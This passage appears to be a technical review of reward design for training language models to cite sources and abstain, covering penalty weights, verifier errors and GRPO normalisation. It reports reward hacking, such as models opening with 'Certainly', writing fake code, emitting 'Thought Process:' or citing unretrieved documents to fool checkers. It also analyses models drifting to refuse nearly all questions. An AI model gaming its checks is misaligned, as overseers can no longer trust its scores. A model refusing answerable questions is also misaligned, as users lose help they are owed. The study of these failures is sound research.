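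### When the verifier rejects a real citation

A wrongly rejected citation costs the model more as $\lambda$ increases. The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from any of these papers. Suppose that a real, supporting citation earns 1 if the verifier accepts it and $-\lambda$ if the verifier rejects it, and that leaving the citation out earns 0. If the verifier wrongly rejects real citations with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected reward for one is

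$$(1-\varepsilon)\cdot 1 - \varepsilon\lambda = 1 - (1+\lambda)\,\varepsilon$$

The table uses $\varepsilon = 0.077$, the error rate of the verifier Goyal used in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*. It gives the expected reward for a single real citation and for an answer with five real citations. The answer earns 1 if all five pass and $-\lambda$ if any fails. If the errors are independent, the verifier wrongly rejects at least one of the five with probability $1 - 0.923^5 = 0.33$.

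| Penalty weight λ | One real citation | Five real citations, one shared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.15 | −2.63 |
| 12 | 0.00 | −3.29 |

At $\lambda = 2$, a real citation is clearly worth including. At $\lambda = 10$, including it earns little more than leaving it out, and near $\lambda = 12$ the advantage disappears, even for a model that never cites a bad source. With one penalty for the whole answer, five citations lower the break-even point to about $\lambda = 2$.

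If the verifier catches every invented citation, each one earns $-\lambda$, and raising the penalty from $\lambda = 2$ to $\lambda = 10$ widens the gap in reward between real and invented citations from about 2.8 points to 10.2. But the rewards for both fall relative to citing nothing, so a heavy penalty combined with an unreliable verifier trains the model to cite less.

Heavy penalties are therefore safer for ID lookups than for judgements of support. Su and colleagues' design fits this, since the penalty for the whole answer depends only on the search log. Their reward also favours short lists of about two to five references. Zhu and colleagues use a judge, but when it fails for technical reasons they leave those cases out instead of scoring the claims as unsupported.

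Rechecking only the rejected citations, as Naboulsi does, also lowers $\varepsilon$. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes a similar arrangement for mathematics, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model rechecked only the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. This improved the trained model's results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer.

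### Errors with a pattern

The calculation assumes that the verifier errs at random. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the pattern of errors usually matters more than their number. Random errors mostly slow learning down. In one experiment Gupta and Joshi review, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% with correct rewards. But this tolerance varies, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when the rewards were reversed for only 30% of questions.

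Checking errors are more dangerous when a model can learn to trigger them. Rule-based checkers usually err by rejecting good answers, for example because of an unexpected format, while judge models more often err by accepting bad ones. On one mathematics test, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, but a judge model accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers. In another study, a judge tended to approve any response that began like reasoning, and after training, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

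Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested such patterns under controlled conditions in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026). They trained models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on sums of decimal numbers, where a program can always compute the true answer, and added specific faults to the verifier. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to open with that word and stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", they learned to write imitation code with made-up results, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

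The results differed because each word came with different behaviour. "Certainly" usually preceded sound arithmetic, so the model kept its ability while earning undeserved rewards. Code-like answers were worse than average from the start, and rewarding them displaced the correct method.

The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. In one test, the verifier accepted wrong answers that were slightly too high or too low. Egashira and colleagues then made it accept such errors in only one direction. This made the verifier more accurate, but the models ended up worse because the fault now pushed them towards consistent over- or underestimates.

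By the same reasoning, a support judge that favours copied sentences may do limited harm, since a copied sentence usually has support. A judge that accepts any passage on the right topic could do more harm, because the model can stop searching for passages that contain the answer.

Wrongful rejections looked much less harmful in these experiments. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed training. The Qwen model switched to Chinese, and the other model, OLMo, added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. But these rewards were either 0 or 1, so a wrongly rejected answer scored no lower than any other failure, and the models could not earn more by declining to answer.

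Suppose the citation penalty is heavy and the verifier's databases contain almost no books. Almost every correct citation of a book then earns $-\lambda$, even if $\varepsilon$ is small on average, and the model can avoid the loss by no longer citing books. This remains a prediction, because none of these experiments trained a model on citations. Gupta and Joshi's evidence is similarly narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

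Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the faulty verifier with an exact one at regular intervals. Using the exact verifier on one step in ten was mostly enough where learning had stalled, but preventing a collapse required using it on one in two. In most cases the models kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct answers.

A verifier's error rate can also change during training as the model's answers change. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring wrongful acceptances and rejections separately, on the model's own outputs, at the start and end of training.

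## Why fabrication is weighted more heavily than other terms

Even with an accurate verifier, a designer must decide how many points to deduct for a fabricated citation. Some designers give fabrication the largest weight in the reward. Pandya (2026), in *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue*, trained six models with 250 million to 7 billion parameters to reply in English and Hindi from numbered passages. The reward deducted 10 points for citing a passage number that did not exist. A correct citation earned 5 points, a wrong one lost 5, and no other component had a weight above 5.

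That experiment cannot show whether the heavy weight worked. Supervised training had already cut the measured hallucination rate to between 0 and 1.4%, and 500 steps of reinforcement learning then changed no overall score by more than 0.008 on a 0-to-1 scale.

The case for heavy weights rests mainly on two arguments, which lead to different weights. The first concerns how confident a model should be before it answers or cites. The second concerns the rest of the reward, because points earned elsewhere can offset the penalty for an invented source.

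### The break-even confidence

Take a model that can either answer a question or abstain. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-\lambda$. If the model would be right with probability $q$, the expected reward for answering is

$$q\cdot 1 - (1-q)\,\lambda = (1+\lambda)\,q - \lambda$$

This exceeds the 0 points for abstaining only when

$$q > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

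The right-hand side is the break-even confidence. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) credits the rule to Chow (1970), whose *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* describes when a pattern recognition system should reject a doubtful case instead of classifying it.

| Penalty weight λ | Break-even confidence | Average reward for answers that are 70% likely to be right | Average reward for answers that are 95% likely to be right |
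|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 80% | −0.50 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 90% | −2.00 | 0.50 |

At $\lambda = 2$, a hundred answers that are each 70% likely to be right gain 70 points and lose 60 on average. At $\lambda = 4$, they still gain 70 but lose 120, so abstaining on all hundred would score better. The required weight rises steeply as the confidence threshold for answering approaches 100%. A threshold of 90% requires $\lambda = 9$, 99% requires $\lambda = 99$, and 99.9% requires $\lambda = 999$.

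The penalty weight is also an exchange rate, since one wrong answer cancels $\lambda$ correct ones. The hours that readers can lose to an invented reference are an argument for a high rate. Kalai and colleagues write that the ideal penalty might reflect the real harm of an error, but consider this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They suggest stating a required confidence $t$ in the instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ for an error, which is the break-even formula solved for $\lambda$. (For $t = 0.75$ they list a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

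A reward with a fixed $\lambda$ sets a single threshold. According to He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, TruthRL uses $\lambda = 1$, for a threshold of 50%, while Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each value of $\lambda$.

The threshold is a minimum for each answer, so at $\lambda = 4$ a model that followed the rule perfectly would answer only when it had more than an 80% chance of being right. He and colleagues show that its accuracy on the questions it answered would be at least 80%, and usually higher. If its chances on three questions were 60%, 85% and 95%, it would skip the first and average 90% on the other two.

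This describes an ideal decision-maker and assumes that the model can tell its better answers from its worse ones. Training makes answering more likely wherever answering brings more reward on average than abstaining, so the model does not need to calculate a probability. Trained models may still miss the threshold, and Che and colleagues show that some drift towards refusing everything.

The same calculation applies to a single citation if leaving it out earns 0, and it gives a reason to penalise fabricated citations more than unsupported ones. A model that copies a passage number from its prompt can be almost certain that the passage exists. At 99% confidence, the citation earns 0.90 on average with $\lambda = 9$. The model is often much less certain that the passage supports the claim. At 75% confidence, a citation earns 0.50 on average with $\lambda = 1$ but −0.25 with $\lambda = 4$.

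A heavy penalty for nonexistent sources should discourage few honest citations if the model can copy its sources from the prompt or the search results. The same weight on unsupported citations would discourage many reasonable citations. A model that writes references from memory may be unsure whether a source exists, so the penalty for nonexistent sources may discourage more of its honest citations.

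### Paying for abstention instead

Some designers give a wrong answer 0 points and an abstention a positive reward $r$. This looks gentler than a penalty, but the incentive is the same. Answering now earns $q$ on average and abstaining earns $r$, so answering is the better choice when $q > r$. Setting this threshold equal to $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ and solving for $\lambda$ gives

$$\lambda = \frac{r}{1-r}$$

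An abstention reward of 0.5 has the same effect as a penalty of 1, a reward of 0.8 the same effect as a penalty of 4, and a reward of 0.9 the same effect as a penalty of 9.

A scheme that gives 1 for a correct answer, $r$ for an abstention and 0 for an error can be converted into one that gives errors a negative reward. Subtracting $r$ from each reward gives $1-r$, 0 and $-r$, and dividing by $1-r$ then gives 1, 0 and $-r/(1-r)$. Neither step changes which choice has the higher expected reward.

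The version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation also gives both schemes the same advantages. Suppose a group contains one correct answer, one abstention and one error. Rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0 produce advantages of +0.93, +0.46 and −1.39, and so do rewards of 1, 0 and −4. If the algorithm only subtracts the average, the second scheme gives advantages five times as large. The threshold stays the same, but the reward has more influence relative to a KL anchor of fixed weight.

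Kalai and colleagues list several national exams that use, or used to use, the same kind of penalty, deducting marks for wrong answers. They note that giving partial credit for a blank answer is equivalent. On a question with five options, deducting a quarter of a point for a wrong answer means that a blind guess scores zero on average.

A large negative number is therefore not what makes a penalty heavy. With a target of 90%, He and colleagues start from rewards of 1, 0 and −9 and can multiply all three by 0.1. The error then costs only 0.9 points, but a correct answer earns only 0.1 and the threshold remains 90%. For any three rewards in which a correct answer earns more than an abstention and an abstention more than an error, the break-even confidence is

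$$\frac{R_{\text{abstain}} - R_{\text{wrong}}}{R_{\text{correct}} - R_{\text{wrong}}}$$

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives Chow's rule in a matching form, as a ratio calculated from the costs of rejecting a case, classifying it correctly and classifying it wrongly. The ratio is the highest chance of error at which classifying is still worthwhile, which equals 1 minus the break-even confidence. According to the paper, the rule is optimal only for a system that knows its exact probabilities, which no real system does.

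The general formula is useful for rewards with several parts, in which a good citation rarely earns a full point. In the Forth Bridge example, correctness was worth 0.6 points, citation support 0.3 and format 0.1. Suppose the model has the right year and might add a passage number that it is unsure of:

- With no citation, the answer earns 0.6, because it gets no format points.
- With a real, supporting citation, it earns 1.0.
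- With an invented one and a fabrication term of −2, it earns −1.3.

The break-even confidence for adding the citation is $(0.6 + 1.3)/(1.0 + 1.3)$, or 83%. A term of −2 has the same effect as $\lambda = 4.75$ in the simple scheme, because a good citation adds only 0.4 points.

Pandya's deduction of 10 points is milder than it looks. A correct citation earns 5 points, so $\lambda = 2$ and the break-even confidence is 67%. If an invented passage number also triggers the 5-point deduction for a wrong citation, $\lambda$ rises to 3 and the break-even confidence to 75%. Both estimates assume that adding the citation affects no other part of the reward.

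### When other points pay for a fabrication

A designer who has chosen a threshold could still set the penalty too low, because an answer with an invented source may earn points for other qualities. Answer B in the Forth Bridge example gave the right year but cited a passage, P7, that did not exist. It earned 0.7 points for correctness and format before any penalty. A penalty of 0.5 would leave it with 0.2 points, more than the 0 for abstaining.

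The next table adds penalties of 0.5 and 0.8 to the earlier comparison of five answers. Answer A is correct and properly cited, D is vague and uncited, and E is an abstention. The table leaves out answer C, which gave a wrong year and an invented source, though C is still part of the group.

| Fabrication penalty | Reward of B | Advantage of A | Advantage of B | Advantage of D and E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
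| 0 | 0.7 | +1.55 | +0.82 | −0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | +1.81 | +0.09 | −0.35 |
| 0.8 | −0.1 | +1.76 | −0.26 | −0.07 |
| 2 | −1.3 | +1.39 | −0.83 | +0.43 |

With a penalty of 0.5, B still has a slightly positive advantage, so training on this group would reinforce an answer with an invented source. With a penalty of 0.8, B scores below an abstention and only A has a positive advantage. With a penalty of 2, as in the earlier comparison, D and E also have positive advantages.

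In this group, B's advantage turns negative at a penalty of about 0.57, while D and E become better than average at 0.9. These turning points depend on the group's average, so they would change in a group with more good or bad answers. In any group, B scores lower than an abstention only if the penalty is above 0.7, which is the most that B can gain over an abstention.

The penalty needed also depends on what the model would do instead of inventing a source. If it would give the right year without a citation, it would earn 0.6. The invented source adds only 0.1 to that, so any penalty above 0.1 means the model scores higher by leaving it out. A penalty of 0.2 would be enough in this case, but B would still score well above an abstention.

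Anything that gives extra points to an invented source raises the required penalty. If a judge mistakenly accepted P7 as support, B would earn 1.0 before the deduction, and the penalty would have to be larger than 1. If each citation earns a bonus but the penalty applies only once per answer, enough invented sources can outweigh the penalty. With a bonus of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.8, one invented source lowers the score by 0.7, but nine raise it by 0.1.

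Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes a training run where something similar happened with wrong answers. The reward for this 4-billion-parameter search agent added up correctness and grounding in the retrieved text, then subtracted points for tool use, repeated queries and malformed actions. Between steps 500 and 1,000, average exact-match accuracy on held-out questions fell from about 26.8% to 19.9%, while the training score was about 0.50 and the grounding measure had reached about 88%. Training collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected that the length limit was cutting answers off and doubled the limit, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

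Verma blames the additive structure of the reward. The model earns points for each part whether or not the answer is correct, so changing the weights would only change which combination of easy points it collects. This argument is persuasive for the weights in that run, but too strong as a general rule. If the penalty for one violation is larger than everything the violation can gain, no combination of other points can offset it. A penalty that large may have other drawbacks, including a higher break-even confidence than the designer wanted.

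### Measuring what a violation can gain

Liu and colleagues built HERALD to find such loopholes in a reward before anyone trains a model on it. Their base reward, $R_0$, gives most of its points for answer quality (a weight of 1.15) and grounding (1.05). It deducts 0.80 for each invalid action, up to 0.55 for general rule-breaking, and much less for tool use and length. The rule-breaking penalty depends on the average of seven yes-or-no checks, one of which tests whether the answer cites an unretrieved document. An answer that fails only that check loses $0.55/7$, or 0.079 points, which is about 7% of the weight on answer quality.

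The audit used saved runs of Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, three sets of questions that require information from several documents. A program edited each run so that it broke a rule, then compared its reward with that of the original. The edit succeeded if the new version scored at least as well. The three main edits were:

- **Search deletion:** remove every search but keep the answer and its citations.
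- **Fabrication:** replace a citation with an ID that does not exist.
- **Citation laundering:** replace a citation with a real document that the model never retrieved.

Of the 600 questions, 593 were suitable for all three edits. Search deletion and fabrication succeeded on none of them, which puts the true success rate below 0.5% with 95% confidence. For laundering, the program chose up to eight replacement documents that shared words with the question and answer. The top-ranked replacement succeeded on 4.3% of questions, and the one with the highest reward succeeded on 6.7%.

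Laundering probably succeeded because a real document can earn grounding points even if the model never retrieved it, whereas a nonexistent one cannot. The most successful laundering edit raised the total reward by 0.814 points, after the existing penalty of 0.079 was deducted.

Liu and colleagues then added a penalty of 1.2 for citing an unretrieved document and tested several multiples of it:

| Multiple | Added penalty | Questions on which laundering succeeded |
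|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.7% |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 4.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.2% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0% |
| 2 | 2.4 | 0% |

The full penalty eliminates every success because 1.2 is greater than 0.814. A penalty of 0.6 stops only the edits that gained less than 0.6. In general, the penalty $\lambda_L$ blocks every edit in a tested set if

$$\lambda_L > \max\,[R_0(\text{edited}) - R_0(\text{original})]$$

The maximum matters more than the average here because reinforcement learning favours high-scoring outputs and could reinforce any replacements that raised the score. Under the base reward, even the best replacement lowered the score by 0.489 points on average, so a designer who looked only at averages would have missed this risk.

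A wider search finds more of them. When the program ranked replacements with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, and kept the highest-scoring one, the success rate rose from 4.4% with one candidate to 13.7% with sixteen. With the added penalty, the rate stayed at zero. Saved HotpotQA runs from four models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters gave similar results, with success rates of 10.6–19.6% under the base reward and zero with the penalty. These tests cover only the edits the program could make, so a new kind of edit might gain more than 1.2 points.

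The audit complicates the case for giving fabrication the largest weight. Liu and colleagues tested every combination of three added penalties: 1.6 for answering without a search, 1.2 for an unretrieved citation and 1.0 for a fabricated one. Laundering failed under every combination that penalised unretrieved citations and succeeded on 6.7% of questions under the rest. The added fabrication penalty made no difference, since the base reward already rejected those edits. The offsetting argument alone would put the heaviest penalty on the violation that gains the most reward, which in this case was citing a real document without retrieving it.

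### Why a larger set of penalties did worse

Liu and colleagues also tried a stricter reward that combined all three penalties with several others for faults such as repeated queries, excessive searching and answers without citations. Laundering succeeded on 3.4% of questions under this reward, and on none when they added only the penalty for unretrieved citations.

The cause was one of the extra penalties, which deducted 0.8 points for citing a passage outside the benchmark's list of supporting passages. Some original answers already broke this rule. If the program replaced their citation with a listed passage that the model had never retrieved, the answer lost 1.2 points for an unretrieved citation but no longer lost the 0.8.

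In one MuSiQue example, the change in reward was made up as follows:

| Part of the reward | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Base reward | +0.814 | +0.814 |
| New penalty for an unretrieved citation | −1.200 | −0.386 |
| End of the penalty for an unlisted passage | +0.800 | +0.414 |

The edited answer therefore scored higher than the original, even though it cited a document the model had not seen. Under the stricter reward, the penalty for unretrieved citations would have had to exceed 1.61 to block this edit.

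Laundering succeeded for 13.9% of the original answers that already had the 0.8-point penalty and for 0.2% of the rest. More edits succeeded under the stricter reward than under the simpler one, although the averages again made the stricter reward look safer. The best laundering edit lost an average of 2.13 points under the stricter reward and 1.69 under the simpler one.

The extra penalties also fell on acceptable behaviour. About a quarter of the runs that met the audit's basic rules for searching and citing lost points under the stricter reward, mostly because of the list of supporting passages. The benchmark's annotators may not have included every passage that could support an answer. The simpler reward did not apply its added penalty to any of these runs.

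### What changed when a model trained on the penalty

An audit of saved answers shows only how a reward ranks them, so Liu and colleagues trained two search agents to see what a model learns from the reward. They trained both with GRPO from the same checkpoint, one on the base reward and one on the base reward plus the 1.2-point penalty. Both runs used the same random seed and question order, and each generated about 5 million tokens. The final test had 256 questions from each of the three sets.

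| Measure | Difference with the penalty, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Citation precision | +2.02 | 0.46 to 3.56 |
| Support recall | +1.46 | 0.33 to 2.64 |
| Unsupported citations | −1.69 | −3.39 to −0.13 |
| Exact-match accuracy | +1.43 | −0.39 to 3.26 |

Citation precision and support recall improved by similar amounts when the agents answered each question four times with some randomness.

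Before the test, Liu and colleagues required the lower end of the confidence interval for the change in accuracy to be above −2 points on each set of questions. HotpotQA passed easily at 0.39 and 2WikiMultiHopQA narrowly at −1.95, but MuSiQue failed at −3.52. The estimated drop on MuSiQue was only 0.78 points, so the test did not show a loss of more than 2 points but could not rule one out.

Citations of unretrieved documents did not become less common under the penalty. In the final test, the agent trained on the base reward never cited an unretrieved document in its 768 single answers or its 3,072 sampled ones. The agent trained with the penalty did so once in its single answers and six times in its sampled ones. Seven cases are too few to show that the penalty made things worse, but there is no sign of an improvement.

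The penalty was also rare during training, applying to only 18 of the 58,368 trajectories (0.03%). These 18 belonged to seven groups of eight answers. GRPO's normalisation cancelled the penalty's effect in two of those groups, so the penalty changed the advantages in five groups out of 7,296.

The improvement in citations across three sets of questions may be due to chance, since it is hard to see how five groups could have caused it. Each reward had only one training run, and a small early difference can lead two runs in different directions. The confidence intervals account for variation between questions but not between runs. The evidence that the penalty fixed the ranking of laundered answers is much stronger than the evidence that it improved the model. A heavier penalty would probably not have helped much, because a penalty of any size affects training only when a sampled answer triggers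 it.

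## What the training algorithm does to a large penalty

GRPO converts each reward into an advantage before updating the model, so the model does not train directly on the penalty the designer chose. A large penalty on one sampled answer changes the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards, which alters the advantage of every answer in the group, including those that contain no fabrication.

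### One fabrication among eight answers

Suppose a model samples eight answers to one question. Four are correct and earn 1 point each, three are abstentions and earn 0, and one has a fabricated citation and earns $-\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.70. At $\lambda = 10$ they are −0.75 and 3.53. The advantages are:

| Penalty weight λ | Correct answer | Abstention | Fabrication | Gap between correct answer and abstention |
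|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.90 | −0.54 | −1.98 | 1.44 |
| 2 | +0.77 | −0.26 | −2.32 | 1.03 |
| 4 | +0.63 | 0 | −2.53 | 0.63 |
| 10 | +0.50 | +0.21 | −2.62 | 0.28 |
| 100 | +0.39 | +0.36 | −2.65 | 0.03 |

Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 makes the fabrication's advantage only a third more negative, and no penalty can push it below $-\sqrt{7}$, or about −2.65. The same increase removes almost half of a correct answer's advantage, and training reinforces abstention instead of discouraging it. At $\lambda = 100$, a correct answer and an abstention have nearly the same advantage.

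As in the Forth Bridge example, the advantage of abstaining becomes positive when the group's average reward falls below 0. Here that happens when $\lambda$ is above 4, the ratio of correct to wrong answers. This agrees with the break-even confidence, which is 80% at $\lambda = 4$, since four of the five attempted answers were right. A designer who sets $\lambda = 10$ wants the model to abstain at any confidence below 91%, so reinforcing abstention in this group is what the designer intends. But eight samples give only a rough estimate of the model's accuracy. If the fabricated answer had been correct, each abstention would have had an advantage of −1.29.

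Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, raising $\lambda$ to suppress fabrication also narrows the gap between a correct answer and an abstention, which weakens the preference for answering over refusing. Without the division, a correct answer would score exactly 1 point above an abstention at every $\lambda$, and the fabrication would have an advantage of −9.25 at $\lambda = 10$.

### When the penalty weight cancels out

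In some groups, $\lambda$ has no effect at all. Suppose seven of the eight answers are abstentions and the other is wrong. The average reward is $-\lambda/8$ and the standard deviation is $\lambda\sqrt{7}/8$, so the wrong answer has an advantage of

$$\frac{-\lambda + \lambda/8}{\lambda\sqrt{7}/8} = -\sqrt{7} \approx -2.65$$

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, point out that in any group with only two different rewards, the normalised advantages depend only on how many answers received each one. Such a group therefore produces the same advantages whether $\lambda$ is 1 or 1,000. With rewards of 1, 0 and $-\lambda$, the size of $\lambda$ matters only in groups that contain a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer. These groups can be uncommon. If a model abstains in 2% of its samples and is right in 80% of the rest, about 12% of groups of eight contain all three.

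*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that normalisation in a group of two keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. In Wei and colleagues' example of one abstention and one hallucination, the abstention would get an advantage of +1 and the hallucination −1, even if the hallucination lost 100 points instead of 1.

Rewards with several parts take more than three values, so $\lambda$ rarely cancels completely. But in a group of $G$ answers, no normalised advantage can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$ in either direction, which is 2 for groups of five and 7.9 for groups of 64. *Cord* (2026), which concerns a different type of language model, similarly shows that with right-or-wrong rewards, the weight of a lone outlier grows with the square root of the group size.

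Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The best answer has an advantage of 1.22 in both groups. A group whose answers differ only by a small formatting deduction can therefore produce as strong an update as a group in which an answer cites an invented source. In the paper's test, removing the division led to faster improvement and higher peak rewards.

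He and colleagues saw the effect of $\lambda$ largely disappear in trained models. When they added division by the standard deviation, the abstention curves for their different confidence targets nearly overlapped, although a higher target should lead to more abstention.

Changing the reward for abstention can also affect the other answers. *TIAR* (2026), which presents a method for training abstention, tested a higher abstention reward on questions the model usually gets wrong. The higher reward raises the group's average, which lowers the advantage of the few correct answers. Accuracy was 0.76% lower than with fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1, while a combined measure of abstention quality improved by only 0.15%. Both differences are small, but the drop in accuracy is consistent with the lower advantage for correct answers.

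Normalisation can also change how confident a model must be for answering to be worthwhile. Bottman and Oblomkov calculated this for logic puzzles in which one verdict earns a guaranteed reward and the other earns a reward only if a checker accepts the model's evidence. The starting model's evidence passed 77% of the time, so the risky verdict should be the better choice only if its reward is more than about 1.3 times the safe one. With normalisation, they calculated that training would favour the risky verdict if its reward were even slightly larger. Groups in which every risky attempt succeeds have little spread in their rewards, so dividing by the standard deviation magnifies their influence. The prediction is untested because they trained their models without this division.

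### How a model can drift towards refusing everything

A heavy penalty can also fail without normalisation. Che and colleagues analyse a model that decides whether to answer before it writes anything, and they call this decision a gate. Let $\pi$ be the probability of answering and $v$ its log-odds, so that $\pi = 1/(1+e^{-v})$. If the model would be right with probability $q$, answering earns $m = (1+\lambda)q - \lambda$ on average, and the expected reward for the question is $\pi m$. A KL anchor of weight $\beta$ pulls $v$ back towards its starting value $v_0$. The combined push on $v$ is

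$$\pi(1-\pi)\,\bigl[\,m - \beta\,(v - v_0)\,\bigr]$$

The factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ multiplies both the reward term and the anchor term, because the reward and the KL penalty depend on $v$ only through $\pi$. When $\pi$ is almost zero, changing $v$ hardly changes $\pi$, so it hardly changes the reward or the distance from the starting model.

The next table shows this calculation for a question that the model gets right 90% of the time, with $\lambda = 4.5$, $\beta = 0.001$ and a starting probability of 88%. Positive numbers push the model towards answering.

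| Probability of answering | Factor π(1−π) | Push from the reward | Push from the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0.106 | 0.048 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.113 | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0045 | 0.00007 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.000045 | 0.000001 |

The anchor's pull becomes more than 400 times weaker as the probability of answering falls from 0.5 to 0.0001, even though the model is moving further from its starting version.

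On its own, this question would never reach the bottom of the table. The model's 90% accuracy is above the break-even confidence of 82%, so both pushes favour answering. Other questions have to drag it down. Che and colleagues give three conditions for this, and in the cases they analyse, removing any one of them prevents the collapse:

- Answering every question loses points on average.
- All questions share the gate's parameters, and the signal that separates easy questions from hard ones has a limited range. Discouraging answers to hard questions then discourages answers to easy ones too.
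- The model itself chooses whether to abstain during training.

A rough calculation shows how strongly a large penalty can push a model toward refusal. Suppose 80% of the training questions are hard, with 25% accuracy, and 20% are easy, with 95% accuracy. At $\lambda = 4.5$, answering everything loses about 2.4 points per question on average. Refusing everything raises the average to 0, and answering only the easy questions raises it to 0.145, so refusing everything achieves almost all of the possible improvement. By the time the model has made that improvement, it refuses nearly every question, and the training signal to resume answering easy ones has become weak.

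The average reward rises steadily while the model stops answering, so a developer watching the curve would miss the problem. The reward starts below zero and climbs towards zero, with the remaining loss shrinking roughly in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is training time. The model can eventually recover, because the gate slowly learns to favour the easy questions, but this may take far longer than a normal training run.

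Strengthening the anchor is an obvious remedy, because the usual strengths are too low. Che and colleagues calculate that refusing everything scores better than the starting model unless the anchor's strength, $\beta$, is above about 0.04 to 0.14, depending on how often that model answers, and they put typical values at 0.001 to 0.05. An entropy bonus, which rewards varied output, fades in the same way as the anchor. Measuring the KL divergence in the opposite direction would preserve a pull towards answering, but standard training does not do this.

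Under a large penalty, a model that answers indiscriminately can easily lose points on average, even with retrieval. Wei and colleagues gave a Llama model retrieved documents before training it, and it answered 48.8% of one benchmark's questions correctly and 43.5% wrongly. With any $\lambda$ above 1.12, its average score would have been negative. Their method uses $\lambda = 1$, which may help explain why it avoided a collapse.

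### Why rare answers face a penalty of 1

When answers become rare, group normalisation in effect replaces every $\lambda$ with 1. If the probability of answering is well below $1/G$, a group almost never contains more than one answer. That answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is right and $-\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is wrong, so its expected advantage is

$$q\sqrt{G-1} - (1-q)\sqrt{G-1} = (2q-1)\sqrt{G-1}$$

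This is positive when $q$ is above one half, whatever the penalty. If the model would get a question right 70% of the time and $\lambda = 4.5$, answering loses 0.65 points on average, so the model should abstain. But in a group of eight responses with one answer and seven abstentions, the expected advantage of answering is +1.06, so training makes answering more likely.

At higher answer rates, the push discourages answering, as the designer intended. If each question has its own gate, these opposing pushes balance at an answer rate of the order of $1/G$. For questions on which the model is between 50% and 82% accurate, the group size, not $\lambda$, then determines how often it answers. Normalisation can therefore lead a model to guess on the questions where a heavy penalty was meant to make it abstain.

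Even where $\lambda$ still matters, increasing it has less and less effect. Che and colleagues calculated the push towards abstention for groups of 256 when the model answers 5% of the time and is right in 30% of its answers. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 50 roughly doubled the push with normalisation, but made it about 87 times stronger without normalisation.

Collecting more samples does not solve the problem. At an answer rate of 0.1%, 99.2% of groups of eight consist only of abstentions, so they contribute nothing to training. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards such groups and samples replacements. It makes more progress per training step, but Che and colleagues prove that the expected reward-driven change per sample stays the same, so the model collapses after the same number of samples.

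These predictions were tested by training a four-parameter gate on fixed outputs from Qwen2.5-1.5B, with groups of 64 and 256 and penalties $\lambda$ of 1, 4 and 9. The push on rare answers did not depend on $\lambda$ at any point tested. When the group size quadrupled, the answer rate at which the normalised push changed behaviour shifted by a factor of 3.79, close to the predicted 4.

### Tests on full language models

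Che and colleagues also trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B on short trivia questions with $\lambda = 4.5$. They allowed only two options for the first token, one for answering and one for refusing, so they could read the probability of answering directly. Their algorithm, RLOO, compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers but does not divide by the standard deviation, so normalisation could not have caused a collapse. The model was right 15–35% of the time on four-fifths of the training questions, and at least 90% of the time on the rest.

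The test used 500 easy questions held out of training. In all three runs, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and by step 8,000 it was no higher than 0.00002. The model could still answer them correctly 94–97% of the time on average when forced to respond. The medians cover only the 432 to 461 questions on which the model's accuracy, measured over 256 forced answers, was above the break-even confidence at every check.

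A control run tested whether the hard questions had caused the refusals. It used the same questions and random numbers and kept the anchor for every question, but ignored the rewards on the hard ones. The median probability of answering easy questions stayed at 1.000 at every check in all three pairs of runs.

The gradients, which determine how training changes the parameters, also matched the theory. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward's gradient had size 0 and the anchor's was below $2\times10^{-10}$. In a control run at the same step, the reward's gradient had size 108. The controls are strong evidence for the shared-gate explanation, because the model stopped answering easy questions only when hard ones were changing the same parameters.

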